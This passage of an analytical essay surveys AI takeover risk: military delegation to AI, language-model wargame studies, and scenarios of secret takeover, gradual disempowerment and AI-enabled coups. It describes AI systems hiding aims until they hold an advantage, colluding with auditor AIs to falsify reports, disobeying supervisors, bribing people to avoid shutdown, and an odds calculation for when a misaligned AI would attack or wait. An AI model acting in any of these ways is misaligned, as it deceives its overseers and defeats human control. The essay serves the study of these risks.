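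The British government rejected calls for a last-resort shutdown power the same month, arguing that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*, 2026). That is true, but such a power could still help if a dangerous system were running in a British data centre.

### Would the defences hold?

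Hardening infrastructure means making it harder to attack or misuse. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that defenders should rely on limits that even a superintelligence could not escape. In their example, two people exchange a secret message while an AI tries to read it. They keep their encryption keys offline, shield their equipment and finally use a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and never reused. Without the key, the AI can't decode the message because every message of that length fits equally well, so five scrambled letters could mean "begin" or "abort".

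The AI could still trick someone into giving it the key. To make this harder, Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest requiring several people to approve important actions. If the AI had an independent one-in-ten chance of persuading each of four people, it would have a one-in-10,000 chance of persuading them all. This protection fails if the same false information fools everybody, as does the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Vermeer and Heitzenrater think layers of protection could slow an attack and give people more time to notice it, though they don't expect perfect security.

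*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* objects that human attackers have already beaten many of the proposed safeguards. Stuxnet reached computers with no internet connection, and people can be talked into bypassing encryption and physical shielding. A superintelligence should find these safeguards easier to beat than human attackers do, and it might invent weapons that nobody has prepared for. Protecting the world's weapons, water, food and power supplies could take years, which may be too long if AI improves quickly.

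The objection is stronger against safeguards that depend on people following procedures than against mathematical and physical limits. Greater intelligence doesn't help anyone without the key decode a message encrypted with a properly used one-time pad. But that example favours the defenders, because encryption can't stop an authorised operator from giving a dangerous order, and most infrastructure has to accept orders from someone.

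Gruetzemacher proposes physical switches that would let people rapidly shut down energy infrastructure, and hardware that makes autonomous machines check for valid authorisation before acting. A remote AI couldn't hack a hand-operated switch with no electronic controls, though it could still deceive the person at the switch. The switch would also have to cut off any backup generators and batteries.

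## Would military decisions be seized or handed over?

A person at a switch is a safeguard only while people still decide when to use it, and an army could hand that decision to machines without being attacked. It might begin by buying software that finds targets faster than its staff can. If a rival buys similar software, both sides have less time to respond, so commanders shorten their reviews. Eventually, officers might almost never refuse a strike, even though they still have to approve each one.

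Armed forces call a person "in the loop" if the machine can't act until that person approves, and "on the loop" if the machine acts unless the person stops it. Faster machines make both arrangements harder to maintain. Breaking Defense describes US Army wargames in which AI found targets in satellite images and passed them to artillery in "tens of seconds" instead of "tens of minutes", with a person approving each order. If approval takes 30 seconds and everything else takes 20 minutes, skipping approval cuts the time to fire by only about 2%. If everything else also takes 30 seconds, skipping approval cuts the time in half.

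Competition can also reduce testing. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the rush to adopt AI can make military organisations less willing to evaluate and debate it thoroughly. An army may then come to depend on a system before it knows when the system fails.

### The case for letting machines decide

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, make the strongest military argument for delegation. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (2024), they dispute the official American view that people and AI working together will outperform either alone. The title comes from a television comedy in which Lucy can't wrap chocolates as fast as a conveyor belt delivers them, so she hides them in her hat. Her supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to speed up.

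Hill and Gerras expect much the same from officers who must approve a stream of machine recommendations. Sensors and drones will produce more decisions than people can make, and a late approval will make the decisions that depend on it out of date. Overloaded officers will then improvise. They may approve recommendations in bundles without knowing what each contains, accept whatever the AI suggests, or change the system's settings without permission, for example so that it handles more cases by itself. Their superiors will still believe people are in control. Hill and Gerras call this an "illusion of human control" and think it could be more dangerous than open delegation, because nobody designed the system to work that way.

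In *Beyond Belief*, the last part of the same series, Hill and Gerras (2024) argue that rivals will delegate military decisions to machines regardless of what the United States does. Russia and China have shrinking working-age populations, and their rulers have reason to fear coups by their own armies but not by machines. Both countries also worry that the United States will do so first. Hill and Gerras quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." They want the United States to build AI that can make lethal decisions by itself, test it against the best human experts and negotiate arms control at the same time. They argue that averting the "robot apocalypse" may require building the technology that would enable it.

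Their account of overload is convincing, but it doesn't show that delegation is the right answer. An army could also hire more reviewers or attack fewer targets. How much speed matters depends on the task. A ship facing a dozen incoming missiles may have no time for human approval, but an air force working through a list of suspected fighters can usually wait an hour, and the decision to start a war can often wait longer.

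Soldiers have sometimes brought down governments by refusing to fire on a crowd, and a ruler with an obedient machine army would no longer need their consent. That would be a takeover by a person, but replacing the soldiers would also remove some of the people best placed to stop a machine.

Testing is harder than the proposal suggests, because an enemy will look for situations that the tests left out. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that a targeting system trained in one environment may give confident but wrong answers in another. An enemy can also corrupt the system's data or feed it misleading signals.

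Others at the War College are more sceptical of AI's abilities. In a podcast from War Room (2026), the college's online journal, Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf drew on repeated wargames to argue that AI is good at processing data but can't master command, and that it may rush people into strategically disastrous decisions. In experiments with army staff officers, reported in Military Strategy Magazine, language models calculated unreliably, reasoned poorly about geography and lost track of earlier information. Better models may fix those faults, but they would not stop people from rushing and could make it worse, because people have more reason to defer to a machine that is usually right.

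### How readily people defer

The best-known testimony about deference to machines comes from Gaza. Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that the army had used a system called Lavender to pick out suspected militants for bombing. Hill and Gerras quote one officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another officer told the magazine that there were always more targets, with "another 36,000 waiting".

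Lavender's role in particular strikes is disputed. The Israeli military says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. But the officers' figures show how a long list of targets can lead to shorter reviews. One officer spending 20 seconds on each target could approve 36,000 in 25 eight-hour days. It would take 60 officers to finish in the same time if they spent 20 minutes on each.

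People also defer to machines in experiments outside the military. In a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) gave some students a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those students did worse at monitoring the aircraft than students without the aid. They missed problems it didn't flag, and they followed its bad advice even when dependable instruments contradicted it. Psychologists call this automation bias.

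How readily people defer to AI seems to depend partly on how much they know about it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public who were not under fire, so the study is weak evidence of how often a tired officer would defer, but it suggests that a short training course could make people more likely to trust AI too much.

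Both computers and their operators have made fatal mistakes with real weapons. In 2003 an American Patriot battery in the Gulf shot down a British Tornado after its computer classified the jet as an incoming missile, killing both airmen. In 1988 the computer on the USS *Vincennes* correctly showed an Iranian airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The ship shot it down and killed 290 people. Defenders of delegation can fairly point out that more deference to the computer might have helped there.

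Machine advice may also change how officers see the people on a target list. Hill and Gerras cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which evaluators judged job applicants as more robotic and less capable of complex emotions when told that an algorithm, not a person, had selected them. Hiring is very different from targeting, but if the effect carries over, officers would take less care when deciding whom to kill.

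### Language models in simulated crises

Deferring to machines is most dangerous when their advice is bad. Researchers have studied what language models would do in a crisis by having them play the leaders of rival countries.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of this kind. It tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each governed a fictional nation for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict. All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly. They tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are now long out of date, and Rivera and colleagues warned that the wording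 of their instructions to the models probably affected the results.

The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful version with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. When they asked it to think about ways to calm the situation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and it stopped launching nuclear attacks. Making its answers less random cut the score by up to 48%.

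Elbaum and Panter go too far in concluding that calls to restrict such models are premature. They tested only one model and didn't measure whether its nations achieved their aims, so the calmer nations may have just given in. If fewer than 50 words can make a model much calmer, a careless or aggressive user can presumably make it much more dangerous.

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran a more demanding test with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

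On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its own move, and then privately chose what it would actually do. The two sides moved at the same time, and each had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A side won outright if it gained enough territory. If neither did, the side that was ahead when time ran out won. To imitate the confusion of war, nuclear-level moves had a 5–15% chance of going further than the model had chosen, and only the model that made the move was told it was an accident.

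| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached "tactical use" or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

(The wins leave out the games that models played against themselves.)

GPT-5.2 changed the most under a deadline. Without one, it usually held back, and its opponents took advantage. When it faced defeat by a fixed turn, it made extreme nuclear threats and attacks, often against opponents that had learned to expect restraint. Payne suspects that its training made it reluctant to escalate but that a deadline could overcome this reluctance. However, the games with deadlines used different crisis scenarios from those without, so he couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Even so, a safety test without time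 pressure could miss this behaviour, and time pressure is the usual reason for delegating military decisions to machines.

Eight of the models' 30 options involved making a concession, and no model chose any of them in any game. Threats usually failed, with opponents backing down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

### Where the "95%" comes from

The most widely quoted result is that AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Payne writes that 95% of games "saw tactical nuclear use", which is 20 of the 21. The exception was GPT-5.2 playing against itself. A game counted if either side reached that level even once, so the figure doesn't mean that a model chose nuclear weapons 95% of the time.

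The category is also broader than its name, because it covers every option at or above 450 on Payne's scale, where 450 is a limited nuclear strike. Two of the higher options are threats, one that targets major cities and demands surrender and another that prepares a final strike, so a game could count without a nuclear explosion. Payne mentions three occasions when a state threatened strategic attack in a conflict that had not crossed the nuclear threshold. If those were three separate games and nobody used a weapon later, the figure for actual nuclear use would be 17 of 21, or 81%. He also gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides made some kind of nuclear signal, so the two results are easy to confuse.

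All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war.

The rules favoured escalation, so even the 81% figure is less alarming than it would be if the games resembled real crises. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and civilian deaths didn't count against the winner. The models were told in one scenario that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", and in another that all options must be considered. No people played the same games for comparison, although Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He also accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

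The study is therefore a poor guide to how often an AI would start a nuclear war, but it provides better evidence of differences between models. Given the same forces and crisis, one model escalated quickly while another held back for 40 turns. A government that switched AI suppliers could unintentionally change the strategic advice it receives.

### What the rules require

American policy doesn't require a "human in the loop" to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on these weapons, 3000.09, instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons, but they can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said in 2023 that a human is always "responsible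 for the use of force", but a commander can be responsible for an attack that a machine chose.

Some weapons already strike without human approval in the last stage of flight, although people still choose where to send them. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from a Canadian research centre, cites reports that Ukraine uses such weapons. They are loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target.

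In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disputed who should set the limits on military use of AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI wasn't reliable enough to run such weapons, though he didn't claim they would always be wrong. The Pentagon replied that it had no wish to use AI in that way, but that a supplier couldn't dictate terms to the military. It labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company went to court.

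OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It said its contract had safeguards too, but the timing illustrates the same kind of competitive pressure between companies that Hill and Gerras describe between states. A company that refuses a use may just lose the contract to a rival. Its refusal protects people only while the government can't get an equally good model elsewhere.

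Governments have gone furthest in promising human control over nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement provides no way to verify compliance. It is also narrower than the American promise because it doesn't mention the information behind the decision, so a president could comply while relying on AI for all warnings, estimates and options.

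A conventional military decision might also lead to a nuclear one, and launch codes would not stop a machine from making the conventional decision. UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor* (2024) describes the work of Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, who argues that if states let machines respond to very fast attacks, such as those with hypersonic missiles, they may in effect be letting machines start wars.

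UN talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. Governments have held them in Geneva since 2014, but decisions require consensus, so one military power can block a treaty. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia among those against. The Geneva group had a mandate to draft elements of an agreement in time for a review conference in 2026, but the mandate left open whether the agreement would be binding.

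Even governments willing to limit military AI would struggle to check each other's compliance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares the problem with a 1987 treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has a similar test for AI, and an army could add or remove a human approval step with a software update after the inspectors had left.

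Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to develop such tests. They also suggest that countries may not be ready for formal limits and could start by telling each other more about their systems. That order seems sensible, though it is hard to get openness from armies that believe secrecy protects them. Hill and Gerras doubt that moral objections can stop a useful weapon at all. The best counterexample is the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers, which governments agreed to before any army had used them widely, though these lasers were much less useful than AI is likely to be.

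### Does the person in the loop still decide?

A signature shows that somebody approved a strike, but not that they could have rejected it. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. An officer who approves everything lets through all 100 errors, while one who has independent information and catches half of them lets through 50. There is a human in the loop in both cases, and the paperwork may look much the same.

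*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell the difference. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. If a machine provides the picture of the battlefield, ranks the options and leaves an officer 20 seconds to object, it does most of the sensing and deciding. The officer keeps only the power to intervene, with little basis for using it.

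When Stanislav Petrov dismissed the false missile warning of 1983, he used knowledge that didn't come from the warning system. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. If a single AI had supplied both the warning and his estimate of American strategy, he might have had no reason to doubt the warning.

A person in the loop is still making the decision if they can take more time, consult a source the machine doesn't control, and choose something it didn't suggest, including doing nothing. Someone who can do none of these is only consenting to the machine's choice. If they lack just one, whether they are still deciding depends on the case. For example, a pilot with two seconds to react can still decide well if she has seen the target herself.

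An army could test whether its officers check the targets a machine proposes by slipping known false targets into an exercise and counting how many they reject. Airport security services test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. If the officers rejected almost none, their approval would be a formality, even if official policy described them as making the decision.

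Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. A government may have no real control over the choice of individual targets but still be able to end the war. Delegation becomes a takeover risk when it includes the decisions people would need to make to withdraw it, such as whether to suspend the system or agree to a ceasefire.

### Error is not takeover

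If a system mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher, its owners can correct it or stop using it. A takeover would require a system that kept pursuing its own aims despite their efforts to correct it.

Chin and colleagues observe that people can also lose control without any machine gaining it. In May 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down about 9% in minutes before they mostly recovered, although none of the programs was designed to cause a crash. Stock exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades afterwards, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Two automated defence systems reacting to each other could start a war that neither government wanted and neither system was designed to start.

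Payne's models lied to their opponents and took enormous risks on behalf of the states they had been told to lead. Nothing in his results suggests that any model sought power for itself. Fujimoto and Benz report that a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues tested 12 models newer than Rivera's, and that some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Such disobedience is more relevant to a takeover than aggression is, but ignoring an order in one scenario doesn't show that a model seeks power or would keep resisting afterwards.

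Delegation makes a takeover easier for a system that aims for one. If officers already approved whatever it recommended, it wouldn't have to break into weapons or bribe anyone. It could exaggerate the threat from a rival, or leave out options that would reduce its own role. People might mistake this for ordinary bad advice. A consistent bias would be a warning sign, though faulty training can also cause one. Gemini, for example, tended to expect more aggression from its opponents than they showed. It would be stronger evidence if a system behaved differently when it thought nobody was checking, or resisted attempts to reduce its authority.

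An army can switch the system off during an exercise to test whether it could still take back its decisions. If its staff can no longer plan a day's operations without the system, the generals have lost much of their ability to overrule it, even though they still have the authority.

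## How does this scenario differ from other ways of losing control?

An army can lose control of its software without a battle if it becomes unable to overrule it. Many people who fear an AI takeover expect a similar loss of control on a larger scale, and few of them expect robot soldiers to play a major part.

Definitions of loss of control vary. Somani and colleagues define it as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. This definition fits a robot uprising well, but it fits less well when a society willingly hands over its decisions one at a time, and it excludes a dictator whose machines do exactly what he tells them.

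### One superintelligence acting in secret

The superintelligence in Bostrom's best-known scenario hides its aims until it has a decisive strategic advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, give a bleak version of this account in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can't choose what AI systems will want, because they grow the systems through training instead of designing them. In their view, a superintelligence with strange goals would probably find better uses for the world's matter and energy than keeping people alive. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) quotes a warning from MIRI that such a machine would wipe people out "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations".

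In the book's main story, an AI escapes from its developer, gathers money and human helpers, and weakens humanity with a disease. It keeps enough people alive to run industry until robots can replace them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know that events would go this way. They compare humanity to a beginner playing chess against a strong program. The beginner can't predict the program's moves but can predict that it will win. The comparison assumes a lot, because a chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent, while a new AI starts with whatever its developers have connected it to.

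### Many systems already at work

Christiano, who doubted that one project could outgrow the world, described a slower failure in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). In the first of its two versions, people train AI systems to improve things they can measure, such as the number of reported crimes or the wealth shown in company accounts. The systems succeed, but reported crime can fall because victims stop reporting it. The takeover happens gradually, not on a single day, as the systems run more of society and people find it harder to tell what is really happening or to change course.

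In the second version, some systems learn to seek influence because influence helped them in training. They obey while they are weak, since disobedience would get them shut down or retrained. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes several automated systems fail at once, the failures spread, and people find they can't remove the systems that remain. This is the non-robot scenario closest to a robocalypse, since some of the failing systems might control weapons.

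A later story by Christiano shows why early accidents might not prevent a loss of control. A factory's AI colludes with the AI that audits it and reports excellent results that never happened. People add sensors and penalize collusion, and the problem seems to go away. But more capable systems eventually find it easier to control the sensors than to do what people want. The agents in the Hugging Face attack tried something similar on a small scale when they looked for ways to falsify their own records.

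Other writers' scenarios differ in the speed of events or the number of systems. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, imagined a "production web" of automated companies that maximize output until they use up water and air that people need. In his faster version, several systems become superintelligent within months and divide the earth among themselves to avoid fighting. Kokotajlo suggested that one of many deployed systems might buy more computers, improve itself and pull ahead, so that a slow start would end the way Bostrom's scenario does.

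The outcome also depends on the systems' aims. Systems trained on a broad range of human judgements have to keep much of the world in good order to score well, so they might leave people alive and fairly comfortable, though powerless. Systems trained only to raise output can ruin a great deal without lowering their scores.

### Losing influence without an enemy

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss of control that could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they need people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers receive about 60% of its income. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate.

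States that live on oil money need their citizens less. They can pay for an army without taxing many people, and citizens tend to have less say in how such states are run. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to have a similar effect in many more countries, because taxes on AI companies would replace taxes on wages, and automated police would replace people who might refuse an order.

Competition would push companies to drop slow human oversight, much as it pushes armies to. Attempts to fix one problem can also make another worse. For example, if AI takes people's jobs and the government supports them with taxes on AI, they depend on a government that no longer needs their work or taxes.

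People might grow richer for years while gradually losing control, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. A steady decline could easily go unnoticed. If people's share of important decisions shrank by 10% a year, they would still make 59% of them after five years but only 12% after 20.

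The account depends on AI becoming better or cheaper than people at almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios generally assume uninterrupted technological progress, although the disruption they describe might interrupt it. Another objection is that people with obedient AI could ask it to warn them and help them keep power. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a warning isn't enough when any company or state that holds back alone will lose out. This reply is persuasive where many rivals compete, but less so if a few governments control most of the advanced chips and can agree on limits.

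Proposed measures of the decline in human control include the share of national income that goes to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision. A search for hostile machines would not detect changes in these measures.

### People who use AI to seize power

Davidson and Hadshar, who also studied robot factories, wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with Lukas Finnveden. If AI replaced soldiers and officials, coup leaders would no longer have to rely on people who might refuse orders or reveal the plot. The paper warns of three developments in particular: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with loyalties that their makers have kept secret, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful AI.

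In this scenario the machines may be perfectly obedient, so better control of AI could increase the danger. A head of state might order military robots to arrest the legislature. A company executive might train a model to favour him, sell it to the armed forces and use it years later. Safeguards must therefore limit the people giving the orders as well as the machines. The report recommends rules on what AI may help anyone do, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and shared access to advanced systems.

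A report by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with severe future suffering, describes a less deliberate way of losing control. A government might introduce strict surveillance to meet a real need to stop people misusing dangerous AI, then gradually use it for other purposes. Such a government could become very hard to remove even if it never planned a coup.

### What the robocalypse adds

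| Scenario | Hostile aim needed? | Capability needed | Own robots needed? | Open fighting? | Likely warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robocalypse | An aim that conflicts with people's, and a willingness to use force | Enough to win a war and keep an army supplied | Yes, or captured weapons | Yes | Machines resist shutdown, seize weapons or attack |
| Secret takeover by one superintelligence | A conflicting aim, but no hatred | Far beyond people and rival AI | Not at first | Little before the final attack | Deception in tests, unexplained copies or spending |
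| Takeover by many deployed systems | Conflicting aims, perhaps of different kinds | Enough to run much of society | No, people have already given them control | Possible, especially in a crisis | False records, collusion, small accidents |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Better or cheaper than people at most work | No, though businesses may use them | Not needed | People's share of income and decisions shrinks |
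| Seizure of power by people | Yes, in the people | Enough to replace soldiers, officials or hackers | Useful but not essential | Possible | Exclusive access, hidden loyalties, weakened checks |

The robocalypse's most important assumption, shared with the two other takeovers by machines, is that AI systems acquire aims people didn't intend and can't correct in time. It also shares with all four accounts the assumption that, at some point, people can no longer reverse what has happened.

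A robocalypse requires several conditions beyond those for AI takeover in general. The machines must choose force over patience or persuasion, and enough of them must fight on the same side. They need weapons that work against people while people's weapons fail against them, and they must keep power and spare parts coming during the war. A takeover can happen without any of these conditions. A robocalypse is therefore less likely than AI takeover in general, unless every takeover would involve a robot war.

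The extra assumptions also affect what people look for. A government that watches only for armed machines could miss a company whose model has a secret loyalty, or an economy in which people make fewer decisions every year.

### Why attack openly at all?

Many people who fear an AI takeover think a visible robot war is unlikely because an intelligent machine would avoid one. Open fighting would warn people and unite them, and it would destroy things the machine could use. A machine strong enough to win easily could probably win without much of a fight, and a weaker one would have reason to wait. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky suggested that people might all die in the same second, without learning there was a conflict.

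Whether a machine does better to attack or wait depends partly on how likely people are to discover or replace it first. Suppose it has a 60% chance of winning an open war today and would have a 95% chance of taking over next year if it were still in place. If the risk of being discovered or replaced in the meantime is 20%, waiting gives it a 76% chance (0.8 × 0.95), so it does better to wait. If developers plan to replace it soon and the risk is 50%, waiting gives it only a 47.5% chance, so it does better to attack now. A robot war is therefore most plausible when a machine has a fair chance of winning and expects to be discovered or replaced soon.

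Widespread robots would make an early attack more attractive to a misaligned AGI, because it could take over machines people had bought for deliveries and housework rather than build an army. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving an enemy or a misaligned AGI. The paper describes hijacked trucks, drones and robots attacking fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while driverless vehicles block the roads to emergency crews. About a million people live or work nearby.

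Vermeer and colleagues leave out robots that states build for war, but including them would strengthen their argument, since these robots come with weapons and with people to maintain them. If such robots raised the machine's chance of winning today from 60% to 80%, attacking now would give it better odds than the 76% from waiting. Even if they also raised its chance of winning an attack next year to 99%, waiting would give it only 79%.

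The numbers are invented, and a real machine would not know its exact odds. Still, they show that a clever machine might not always prefer a quiet takeover. Vermeer and colleagues recommend making civilian robots more specialized, so that a hijacked lawnmower could do little except mow. That would not help much with military robots, because they are specialized for using force. But captured robots would still depend on people to run power stations and make repairs, so they make a devastating first attack more plausible than a lasting conquest.

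### Whose intent drives the killing?

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) groups scenarios in which AI kills all or nearly all people according to who intended to kill: no one, a state, another institution, a few individuals or the AI itself. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first one it matches, and the intent needs to cover only some of the victims. The paper illustrates each category with a story.

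| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | Part played by robots |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A machine economy replaces farming, and people starve | They put down human revolts |
| States | Automated border defences escalate into world war | They fight for states |
| Other institutions | Robotics companies go to war with governments | They fight for companies |
| Individuals | Small groups rehearse mass murder in simulated worlds, then carry it out | None in particular |
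| AI | Two AGI systems seize the internet and many robots, and win a world war | They fight alongside human allies |

The robocalypse belongs in the last row, but robots fight in four of the five stories. In the state version, governments program their drones to retaliate when a rival crosses a line. Each retaliation triggers another, and leaders who want to stop look weak. The drones keep fighting even as the people they defend die out. They would be following orders, though someone who saw only the battlefield might think they had revolted.

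In the AI version, a social media company's AI tries to avoid being switched off by bribing and frightening an employee of another company into handing over an AGI, which then takes control of the internet. A large minority of people side with the machines. The survivors live pleasantly under machine rule until a robot economy no longer needs them. Even here, people supply much of the army and keep the economy running during the war.

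The stories show that robot armies could kill nearly everyone for different reasons, and that preventing one kind of war may not prevent another. They are not forecasts, and some details already look premature. In Critch and Tsimerman's account, humanoid robots become common in 2027, perhaps making up 2% of the humanlike figures on city streets, but such robots are still rare. The taxonomy covers only mass killing, so it excludes a robocalypse that leaves most people alive under machine rule.

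### RAND's study of extinction

Killing everyone is a different task from taking over, and in some ways harder. Vermeer, who assessed the last-resort measures against a rogue AI, also led a RAND team that studied whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would want to. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

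Vermeer summarizes the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and cold would probably not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered.

The team considered pandemics a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. An AI might come closer to killing everyone by using several engineered diseases, but it would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

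The third route was to change the climate deliberately. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles. An AI could in theory make the whole planet uninhabitable if it arranged huge-scale production of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and kept inspectors from noticing.

According to Vermeer, none of this could happen by accident, and every route would be "immensely challenging". An AI would need all of the following:

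- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going after society collapsed and people stopped supporting it

The first and last of the four abilities resemble two of Singer's conditions for a robot revolt. RAND's team thought someone might create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

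None of the three routes is a robot war, though a machine that outlived human society would presumably need robots to maintain itself. The findings are less reassuring about takeover than about extinction. An AI trying to kill everyone would have failed if 800,000 people survived, but those survivors could hardly stop it from ruling. An AI whose only goal was to rule would not need the first ability.

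Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on the worst greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance, all of which would also protect people from each other.

### What surveys have asked

In autumn 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals (Grace et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Each respondent saw only one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

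| Cause the question named | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median answer to the second question is twice as high as the median for the first, though it should be lower, since losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause such an outcome. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, and many researchers probably don't have a settled estimate. Only about 15% of those invited took part, so the sample may differ from the field.

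The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, made up of specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events. Participants exchanged arguments and could revise their answers. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the median AI specialist. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were about 2% for superforecasters and 12% for AI specialists.

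The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and had them discuss their differences for eight weeks in 2023, but hardly any of them changed their minds. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Their estimates for severe harm of any kind over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon powerful AI would arrive and what would count as a catastrophe.

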